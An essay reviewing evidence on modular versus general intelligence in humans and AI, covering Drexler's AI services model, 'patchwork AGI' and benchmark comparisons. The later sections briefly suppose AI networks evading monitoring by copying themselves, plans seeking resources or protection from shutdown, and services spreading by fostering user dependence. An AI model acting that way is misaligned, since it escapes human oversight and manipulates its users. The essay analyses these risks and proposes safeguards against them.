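People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and found that the correct choice made up 19% of answers for abstract rules, 29% for everyday factual rules, and 64% for rules about what people may or must do. These figures somewhat overstate success because they count only the four most common kinds of answer. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (Van Lier, Revlin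 and De Neys, 2013) gives typical figures of about 10% for standard versions and 65–80% for "social contracts", in which someone must meet a requirement in return for a benefit.

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, attributed the improvement to natural selection. People can't benefit from trading favours for long unless they can spot those who accept favours without returning them, so selection should have produced a mechanism for detecting cheaters. She also tested rules worded so that looking for cheaters leads to a logically wrong choice of cards. Most people made that choice, which suggests that social contracts don't simply make people more logical.

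Cosmides and colleagues tested whether people are good at checking any rule about what is allowed, or particularly rules about exchange. They changed details that shouldn't matter if the ability were general. They report that people looked for violations much less when a violation would be accidental, when it wouldn't benefit the violator, or when the situation made cheating difficult. This is good evidence that people's reasoning is sensitive to cheating in particular. It is less clear that the sensitivity comes from a separate evolved mechanism, since anyone who understands why cheating matters might also ignore innocent mistakes.

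Some of the sharpest criticism came from Dan Sperber, who himself supports massive modularity. In *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, he and Vittorio Girotto argue that psychologists had not yet tested Cosmides's hypothesis, because they had relied almost entirely on the four-card task, which was the wrong tool. Psychologists also disagree about how people solve the puzzle, and Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories. The one that best fits their data dates from 1970 and doesn't involve a cheater detector. Under this theory, people differ in how far they realise they should look for cases that break the rule. But the model estimates how common this insight is from the answers themselves, so it doesn't explain why a rule about beer should produce more of it than a rule about the letter D.

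We might also expect a specialised mechanism to work without much help from general reasoning. Van Lier and colleagues gave 281 students a written scenario that contained either a social contract or a descriptive rule with no exchange in it, and made some of them remember a pattern of dots while they chose their cards. Remembering the dots lowered scores on the descriptive rule but not on the social contract. In a smaller experiment, scores on a short reasoning test correlated at 0.38 with success on the descriptive rule and only 0.16 with success on the social contract. However, with about 55 people in each group, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

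Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues got the opposite result in 2011. They gave 112 people a 70-item version of the task, and general intelligence predicted success on the evolutionarily familiar problems better than on the arbitrary ones. Even if reasoning about cheaters is effortless, it needn't be innate, since reading also becomes effortless with practice and humans didn't evolve a module for it.

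Language models have no evolved cheater detector, but *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that their success on a set of reasoning problems that includes the Wason task also depends on what a problem is about. However, the models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up a pattern that human modules produced. The Wason results show that people don't reason about every subject with one set of logical rules, but not that a separate mechanism handles cheating or that similar mechanisms handle everything else.

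### What mental tests have in common

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. The same is true of mental tests. People with large vocabularies are, on average, also better at puzzles with shapes and at remembering lists of numbers. Spearman explained this with a single general factor, which he called g. In the simplest version of the theory, a person's score on test i is

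xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on g, and sᵢ is an ability that only test i measures. If we standardise all the scores, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ, which is positive whenever both tests depend on g.

The positive correlations are a problem for a mind made of completely separate modules, but they don't establish that g is a single mechanism. Suppose there are only three independent abilities, a, b and c, which vary equally from person to person, and that the scores on three tests are

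x₁ = a + b
x₂ = b + c
x₃ = c + a

Each test draws on two abilities, and any two tests have one ability in common, so every correlation is 0.5. Spearman's equation fits these correlations perfectly if every λ is about 0.71, even though no ability contributes to all three tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that modules could produce positive correlations if they share parts. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that positive correlations could also arise because separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well finds it easier to learn mathematics.

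A general factor in test scores also describes how people differ from one another, which doesn't establish that each person's mind relies on one general mechanism. Cars with powerful engines tend to have good brakes because expensive cars have both, but the engine and brakes are still separate mechanisms. The same caution applies to the general factor that researchers have found in AI benchmark scores.

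Evidence from the brain is more direct. The neuroscientist John Duncan identified a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task, and named it the multiple-demand network. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with localised brain damage. Damage to these regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage elsewhere did not.

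So the brain seems to contain machinery that contributes to many unrelated tasks. This machinery depends on other regions for language, vision and much of what a person knows, so it isn't a complete general reasoner. Duncan suggests that it breaks a task into parts and focuses on each in turn. That function would be specific, but it would help as much with a tax return as with a chess problem.

General intelligence may also be much older than humans. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed research on other animals in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), and concluded that recent studies of rodents and primates were consistent with those animals having it. They warned that a statistical factor in animal test scores might not measure general intelligence, and called for further tests, particularly in primates. If mice have some general intelligence, humans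 didn't need language or schooling to acquire it, but its presence alone can't explain why humans rather than mice became dominant.

### More with less, or more with more?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think general ability contributes a great deal to people's most impressive achievements. They distinguish capability from intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". For example, physicists can use the inverse square law, under which a force or signal falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles, for gravity, electric charge, sound and light. A calculator does many things well but can't adapt one of its procedures to a new kind of problem, so Krakauer and colleagues don't regard a gifted mathematician as just a vast collection of calculators.

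They also point to how quickly people learn from words. In one line of experiments, monkeys and humans learned by trial and error which symbols went together in each of two contexts. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, came to represent the contexts in an organised way. Verbal instructions could produce the same organisation in a human brain within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this kind of change in a language model.

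The philosopher Daniel Kilov thinks this standard is too high for humans to meet. In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), he argues that experts mostly do "more with more", by collecting a huge number of patterns that each work in a narrow range of cases. He compares expertise to an archipelago, a group of islands with few connections, and argues that an AI made of millions of specialised modules would deserve to be called generally intelligent too.

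His evidence begins with analogies. In a 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups and sending them along separate roads. When the researchers disguised the story as part of a memory test, only three of 15 participants found the solution, and perhaps only one clearly used the story. In another experiment without hints, success rates were 35–43%. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone succeeded in one experiment, and 76% found at least part of the solution in another.

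In 1991, Laura Novick and Holyoak found a similar difficulty in mathematics. Students learned a method for arranging plants in a garden, then tried to solve a problem with the same structure about a marching band. Only 50–68% applied the method to the new problem, even when the researchers told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

Expert skill can be just as narrow. Kilov cites a study in which surgeons' scores on a virtual-reality surgery simulator did not correlate with their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had done. Only previous experience with that simulator predicted the scores. Surgical skill may be very specific, or the simulator may have been a poor imitation of surgery. Studies of chess don't have that problem. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of their advantage disappears when the pieces are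 placed at random. In another experiment, strong players solved four puzzles by using the same pattern, then used it again on a fifth and missed a better solution that weaker players found.

Kilov extends the argument to creativity, which seems the hardest ability to explain as a collection of narrow skills. He draws on the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 theory of blind variation and selective retention, which holds that people produce many ideas without reliably knowing which are good, then keep the few that work. The theory predicts that each new piece of work has about the same chance of success as the last, so people have more successes mainly by producing more. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications.

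Kilov suggests that scientists with several great discoveries may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, some will get at least 15 heads by chance (about 207 of them, not about ten as he says). Luck surely matters, but some scientists may also be more likely than others to produce important work. A scientist who writes n papers, each with the same chance p of being important, can expect np important papers, and p may be much higher for one scientist than for another. Sinatra and colleagues found lasting differences of this kind. A constant p also doesn't mean that ideas arise blindly, as mutations do. Even a physicist who is wrong nine times out of ten is choosing from a tiny and unusually promising part of all possible ideas.

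### Does narrow expertise rule out a general learner?

The studies of surgeons and chess players test skills that people already have, not the abilities that enabled them to acquire those skills. A chess champion may be no better than anyone else at surgery, but could have trained as a surgeon instead. Years of practice can produce a very narrow skill even if the ability to learn from practice is general. Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones applies to experts as well as to chess programs.

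If how quickly people learn chess didn't predict how quickly they learn a language or a card game, even among people with similar backgrounds, that would be evidence against a general learner. The correlations among mental tests make such a result unlikely, though they don't show how much learning depends on a shared mechanism. The tumour experiments also support Krakauer and colleagues' view more than they first seem to. People rarely noticed the analogy by themselves, but most used it after a short verbal hint.

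Kilov accepts that people sometimes transfer ideas between fields. His evidence undermines the idea that experts derive everything from a few deep principles, and it supports the conclusion that most expert performance depends on specialised knowledge. But when he extends the argument from human expertise to an AI made of specialised modules, he doesn't explain how the AI would acquire its modules. People learn new skills throughout their lives, whereas engineers might have to build or train each of the AI's modules. If the system couldn't learn new tasks itself, it would be no more generally intelligent than a library of specialist programs.

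## Could many narrow AI systems add up to a general one?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that a collection of AI systems could be generally intelligent even if none of them were a general agent. A library of specialist programs can't learn a new task, but one of the programs might be able to build another specialist when someone needs it. Drexler calls this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

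### A service that builds other services

A service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. It is bounded, meaning that the system delivers a particular result within limits on time and resources. The system may still know a great deal. For example, a translation service could draw on history, chemistry and psychology to choose the right words, but it would use this knowledge only to translate the given text and would then stop.

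Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan, and no existing service can do it. In Drexler's model, one service works out what the hospital needs and asks about anything unclear. Other services design, train and test the new system, and still others monitor and upgrade it after release. The collection of services has gained a skill, although the services that built the scan reader haven't changed and the scan reader itself may never learn anything more.

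Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because they confuse existing skill with the ability to learn. Chollet also distinguishes the two. They go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that works without further learning.

AI research is a set of human tasks, so if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research too. Better AI services could then help build still better ones. Drexler argues that this feedback loop doesn't need the self-rewriting agent that many accounts describe, because jobs such as designing chips and writing benchmarks are only loosely connected and none of them requires competence at everything. The services could build a general agent if someone asked for one, but they wouldn't need it to keep improving.

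This is a good argument that rapid progress doesn't require a self-modifying agent. It is a weaker argument against generality, because the service that works out what a hospital needs might have to do the same for a shipyard. In 2019 people still did this work. Programs could search for better neural networks, but a researcher had to define what they searched through, and Drexler expected such work to depend on human insight for some time.

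### After language models

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI published its language model GPT-2. When he reviewed his predictions in 2023, he said he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought the services model fitted well, since developers use prompts and further training to give a general model a focused role. But he conceded that language models undercut, though not decisively, his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He had also come to think that people would probably build general agents.

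Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable, independent agent. He deserves the credit, but many of those services turned out to be the same general model used in different roles.

Drexler's later essays rely much less on AI systems being narrow. *The Resource Frame* (2026) treats intelligence as a pool of capabilities that people can combine and direct. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how people might organise a large project this way. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and monitoring reveals what needs to change. He says smarter systems would do better in each of these roles.

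The later proposal is therefore an argument about goals more than generality. It suggests that very capable AI could work without persistent goals, even if every model in the organisation were generally intelligent. *The Resource Frame* claims only that some such arrangements are possible, not that everyone will choose them. A sympathetic guide, *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI*, notes that Drexler says little about when people would still want agents, or about the trend towards very large models.

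### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's services are developed deliberately. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), considers a network that nobody designed as a whole. It proposes that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that is generally capable even though no single agent is.

An agent in such a network would send each task to whichever agent had the right skill or tool. If no single agent could do the whole task, several would divide it up or work on it together. Communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to find and use one another's abilities.

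Cost would keep the agents specialised. If a cheap model could sort a company's emails for $10 a day, and a frontier model would cost $100 but prevent only $20 worth of mistakes, the company would save money by using the cheap model. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialists might keep a small price advantage even if frontier models became much cheaper. The software around a model can also specialise it, because instructions and tools that help with legal work may get in the way in other work.

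The network might become general gradually, as agents with new skills joined it, or suddenly, if someone introduced a much better orchestrator (a program that splits a task among other systems and combines their results). It could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

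Since no company would announce such a system, they suggest watching for several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.
- The best teams of agents solve increasingly difficult tasks.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of capability at an increasing rate.
- Some agents settle into stable, closely connected groups, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

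A sudden jump in problem-solving would be especially strong evidence that narrow systems were adding up to a general one if the agents were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. But monitoring would be hard because agents can copy themselves, disappear and return.

Almost any useful combination passes the first half of the first test. A camera and a printer can together print a photograph, which neither can do alone. Breadth is harder to achieve, and a network with broad skills might still fail at a task nobody had prepared it for. The case for a patchwork also depends on how limited its members are. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a network must now do much more to be more general than its best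 member.

### Who supplies the generality in a financial report?

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the patchwork with a financial report that a single agent may be unable to produce. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the task and requests market news and company filings from agent B. Somebody or something must first have worked out that the report needs these documents, then figures from them, then an analysis. If A can work this out, and could do the same for a medical or legal report, it already has much of the patchwork's generality. If a programmer wrote the sequence in advance, A could be a very simple program, but the programmer would have supplied the understanding, as the designers of a chess program may supply its skill.

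Agent B searches for the documents. Finding a filing by company name and year is narrow work, but choosing which of a thousand news stories matter to the company takes broader knowledge, because a drought, a lawsuit or an election might affect its profits.

Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. It is the best candidate for a truly specialised mechanism, since a program could do this well for standard documents and be useless for anything else.

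Agent D receives the figures from C and the market news from B, then writes and runs code to analyse trends. Suppose revenue fell by 20% because the company sold one of its divisions. A program that only fitted a line to the figures would make the business appear to be failing. To avoid this, D has to connect the drop in revenue with the news of the sale, which takes some general knowledge of how companies work.

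Finally, A combines the results into a summary, which requires judging what matters to the reader. A good orchestrator would also notice if something was missing and send an agent back for it.

If the next request were for a plan to repair a factory, other specialists might replace B, C and D, but A would do much the same job. Most of the generality is therefore in A, and the rest is in whatever broad knowledge B and D use. Tomašev and colleagues are right that the team can do something no member can, but A might lack only a search tool and a way to run code. With those, it could perhaps write the report alone.

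### Can the orchestrator be narrow?

One objection to the whole idea, which the example suggests, is that a capable orchestrator would itself be the general intelligence. Critics have told Drexler that either his services leave out the most important part of intelligence and can't do the hardest work, or one of them contains enough of it to be an AGI. Richard Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a service able to combine others for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and great skill at planning.

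One reply is to do without an orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think agents might simply borrow or buy skills from one another. Drexler suggests matching tasks to services automatically, by representing both as lists of numbers that capture what they are about. A common measure of how well a task t matches a service s is

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A simple program can calculate this score for every service and send the task to the one with the highest. Such a network can sort its problems without a central reasoner, as Barrett's enzyme-like modules do.

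This seems workable for a task that one service can complete. But a request to find out why sales are falling doesn't closely match any one service. Something has to break it into smaller questions about prices, competitors and customers, then replace those questions if sales turn out to have fallen in only one region. Similarity scores don't provide a way to do that.

Another reply is to divide the orchestrator's work among several systems. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that human organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood the whole project. This is good evidence that a project doesn't need one mind that understands all of it, but it does little to show that the parts can be narrow, because every engineer was a general intelligence who could ask an unexpected question or learn a colleague's job.

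Ngo also doubts that people can split every complex task into separate services. As he wrote his essay, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, drew on broad background knowledge, and revised that impression as he went. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

Drexler could answer that programmers have spent decades learning to divide complicated systems into parts with clear connections between them. Ngo accepts that a general intelligence might well have parts, but he objects to requiring that people be able to understand what each part does, since training often finds better arrangements than people can design. He says that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would too, and CAIS would no longer differ from an ordinary general mind.

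The orchestrator objection therefore shows that anyone who claims a network is general without any general member has to explain how the network divides up an unfamiliar task. Calling the parts narrow doesn't explain this, and neither CAIS nor the patchwork hypothesis explains it fully. The objection doesn't show, however, that a general system must be a single model.

### Would one integrated model do better?

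Even if a network of specialists could do everything, a single model might do it better. Ngo notes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed similar faculties, combining the services in one system would be more efficient, particularly if that system could also learn new tasks quickly. He argues that such a system would look like the AGI that CAIS was supposed to replace.

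Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the report with Drexler, expected integrated systems to replace separate services gradually. He thought a single system would outperform a set of services on any particular task once it had enough data, computing power and capacity, but that the services would usually do better until then. Harder tasks need more of these resources, so at any given time people would use combinations of services for the hardest tasks, then replace them with integrated models and move on to even harder tasks.

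Drexler replied that different subjects have few direct links, so a system that plans chemical synthesis gains little from a close connection to one that reads ancient Greek. He added that separate components are easier to train and reuse. Shah agreed that a modular system would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but suspected that subjects seem separate partly because human minds are limited. Researchers could test this by training two networks on different tasks, letting each use the other's internal layers, and measuring how much each improved.

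If Shah is right, a patchwork of narrow systems could be the first to reach each new level of difficulty, but it might not stay the best for long. On his view, a network of agents might look impressive in any given year without showing that specialists will always be enough.

### Teams against single agents with equal computing power

Teams of AI agents often score higher than one agent, but they also tend to use more computing power. Extra attempts can help even without any teamwork. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent. If it answers each question three times and goes with the majority, its chance of being right is

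0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78%. A fair comparison must give the single agent as much computing power as the team.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with several kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They gave the single agents and the teams the same budget of "thinking tokens", the pieces of text that a model generates as it reasons. They used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5 families. The single agents matched or beat the teams.

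Their explanation draws on a result from information theory. Let A be the correct answer, C everything the first agent has read, and M the message it passes to a second agent. If the message depends only on what the first agent has read, then

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the original documents did, and it may leave out a detail that turns out to matter. A single agent that makes perfect use of the documents therefore has an advantage.

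Real models don't use long documents perfectly, and a good summary may be easier to work with than 300 pages of source material. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up with a single agent when that agent has trouble using all the material it has been given, or when the team can use more computing power.

*PACE* (2026) finds a similar pattern in published results, with an exception. In one set, teams beat a model that answered once in 42% of comparisons, but beat a model that answered several times and took the most common answer in only 25%. On average, they scored 4.1 percentage points below the model that answered repeatedly. This probably overstates the gap, because the published scores for single models were the best anyone had observed. In another set, with roughly equal computing power, two kinds of team beat repeated answering, by 1.3 points for models that debated one another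 and 2.7 for a system that combined several models' answers.

So coordination sometimes helps, but much of the apparent benefit of teams comes from extra computing power. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether narrow systems can add up to a general one, because the teams were made up of general language models. A patchwork is supposed to gain from differences between its members, such as access to different data and tools. A fair test would compare a network of real specialists with one general agent that could use the same data and tools, on tasks that neither had been prepared for.

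### Can a network have a goal that its parts lack?

CAIS is also supposed to avoid a single system that relentlessly pursues one aim. Drexler observes that a group of rational agents needn't behave like one rational agent. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the group were maximising some score u, we would need

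u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

which is impossible.

A group can steer towards an outcome without having a perfectly consistent goal. A company's employees want many different things, yet the company may pursue profit for decades. Tomašev and colleagues also compare groups of AI agents to companies, and suggest that such a group could have motivations its members don't share.

Ngo describes how a network of services could become like a company of this kind. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI system or the work of another, the firm has little reason to keep the executive, and might then join the systems together and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. Shah thought people would stay involved in important decisions, much as drivers follow a navigation app but check that it isn't sending them down a closed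 road. People become less able to check the advice as it becomes harder to understand.

Shah also gave an example of how bounded parts can serve a long-term goal. One service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Neither has a goal that lasts beyond its own short task. Shah first thought the combination wouldn't seek money or protection from being switched off to achieve its goal. He withdrew this after another researcher pointed out that a plan to cure cancer could include such steps. Shah thought the problem would still be easier to deal with if those steps were in the plan rather than in either service, because people could read the plan before the second service acted on it.

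A system can have a goal that its parts lack, as with the autopilot and its arithmetic chip. The goal in Shah's example is supplied, but it would become persistent if the network kept making new plans to achieve it and nobody could stop the network.

Drexler's main defence is to have some components propose plans while others compete to find faults in them, and to limit each component's time and budget. A commenter on his proposal in *The Open Agency Model* objects that developers could limit a single agent's time and budget in the same way. That seems right, so the advantage of dividing a system must come from messages that people can read and critics that don't share the planner's task.

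These protections work best against a goal that some component represents. But Drexler himself expects networks of services to develop "tropisms", tendencies named after the way a plant grows towards light. For example, if companies keep and copy the services that people use most, those that encourage dependence will spread, even though nobody gave them that aim and no part of the network contains a plan to achieve it.

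## Have specialised or general AI systems proved more capable?

AlphaGo could beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. Large language models are more general. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text soon overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. General models have since caught up with specialised systems in several other fields, but not all.

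A system can be specialised in its design or in its training. Stockfish is specialised by design, since it accepts only chess positions. A language model accepts any question, but its developers may have trained it heavily on one subject. So when a language model beats a specialist program, we can't tell from the result alone how much of its skill came from general training.

### Mathematics

In 2024 the strongest systems at competition mathematics were specialists. Google DeepMind tested two of them on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry problems. One component proposed extra points and lines to draw, and another deduced what followed from them. Together the two systems solved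 four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, general models did better under the students' time limit. An experimental reasoning model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Both read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose, while Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems. Specialised systems had improved too, and Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, also solved five.

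Every Olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, but in October 2026 OpenAI published work by an unreleased model on research problems. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes the 372 results as solutions to open problems, or substantial progress on them, in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, so those results didn't depend on an orchestrator dividing the work among several agents.

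One model therefore covered many branches of mathematics, whereas two years earlier DeepMind had used a separate system for geometry. That breadth is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the model's training was mathematics or how good the model is at anything else. The 2025 Olympiad is better evidence that a general-purpose model can match specialists, although its problems were much easier.

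### Robotics

Robots are a harder test for language models, which learn mostly from text and images. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* described a test in which several of them controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

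OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at housework by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Artificial Analysis tested only language models, so its results don't rank them against specialised robot software. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robots, makes that comparison. It rates "policies", programs that turn what a robot senses into movements, on a scale like the one for chess players. If one policy's rating is d points higher than another's, its odds of getting the better score on the same benchmark are

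odds = 10^(d/400)

Language models hold the top two places, above every program designed for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2,051, compared with about 1,250 for π0, the best policy in October 2024. That gap makes Astra about 100 times as likely to win as to lose against π0. Language models are still slow and expensive, however. On the hardest tasks in one set of tests with real robots, the top language model finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115.

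These models control robots by writing code, so models that code well should also control robots well. Playground finds that they mostly do, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding and robot scores across 21 language models. But Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by about nine. Accounting for general intelligence scores as well only reduces the gap to 362 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved on its predecessor at coding far more than Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra, but its robot rating rose by only 70 points, compared with 317 for Astra.

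Playground suspects that some companies have trained their models specifically to control robots. If so, the leading models have general designs but partly specialised training. The public results can't confirm this, but it would explain why two models with similar coding skills can differ so much at controlling robots.

Specialists may also keep an advantage in handling objects. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reported on a simulated contest. Four general models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once someone told it to use the handles. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out a few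 weeks later, so the gap may have narrowed, but the dishwasher results suggest that handling objects is still a weakness.

### Chess and protein structures

Specialised systems still play chess better than general ones. The chess engine Stockfish can run on a phone and beat any human player. In August 2025, eight general models played a knockout tournament on Kaggle, and OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, roughly the level of a casual player, while the best engines are rated above 3,500. Newer models may play much better, but a language model uses far more computing power than an engine needs to find a good move.

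A general learning method can also produce narrow systems. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

Protein-structure prediction also still relies on specialised programs. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures determined in laboratories, and in 2020 it achieved a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100 in the field's regular contest. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, so it is broader but still far from general. A language model can explain what a protein does and run AlphaFold for a biologist. The combined system is general and excellent at predicting structures, but AlphaFold makes the predictions.

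Both jobs have a fixed kind of input and output, and developers could obtain either a large collection of correct answers or unlimited practice games. But mathematics in Lean also offers unlimited practice with automatic checking, and specialised systems lost their lead there. This may be because a proof can use an idea from any branch of mathematics, while everything that matters about a chess position is on the board. The explanation is plausible, but a handful of fields is too few to establish it.

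### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. Researchers can look for a general factor in AI scores with a method called principal component analysis. Suppose that four models take three benchmarks and get these invented scores:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
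| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The average on each benchmark is 50. We subtract it from every score, so A's results become −20, −40 and −30. Then we look for the weights that make the weighted sum

z = w₁ × coding + w₂ × maths + w₃ × science

vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise we could increase the variation just by choosing bigger weights. The best choice here is to weight all three benchmarks equally, at about 0.58 each. This is the first component, and it puts the models in the same order as their averages.

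The squares of all 12 adjusted scores add up to 6,800, and the squares of the four values of z add up to 6,000, so the first component accounts for 88% of the variation. If we knew only a model's average, we could guess each of its scores to within 10 points.

The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Its weights are 0.71 for coding, −0.71 for maths and 0 for science, so it separates models that are better at coding from those that are better at maths. It accounts for the other 12%.

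Epoch AI did this with real scores in 2025, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models that had results on at least eight of them. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model with a high value was generally good at science questions, programming, mathematics and games. Many models had not been tested on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar results elsewhere in the data, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it was.

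The second component separated tasks that require a series of actions, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, from video questions, other visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title mentions "Claudiness". This component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it probably isn't just noise, because it matches Anthropic's known focus on agents that write code.

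Another way to measure the agreement is to compare how two benchmarks rank the same models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for those of different types, so a model's rank in one field is a good guide to its rank in another.

### One ability, or many that improve together?

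Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

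The main reason for caution is that newer models are usually larger and trained on more data with more computing power. Suppose two models from 2024 score 30 and 10 on coding, and 10 and 30 on maths. Two models from 2026 score 90 and 70 on coding, and 70 and 90 on maths. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at maths. Across all four models, however, the correlation between coding and maths scores is 0.8. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

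Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most developers train on much of the same web text, which contains both programs and proofs. A larger model can learn more of both, so its scores on the two would rise together even if it used separate mechanisms for each.

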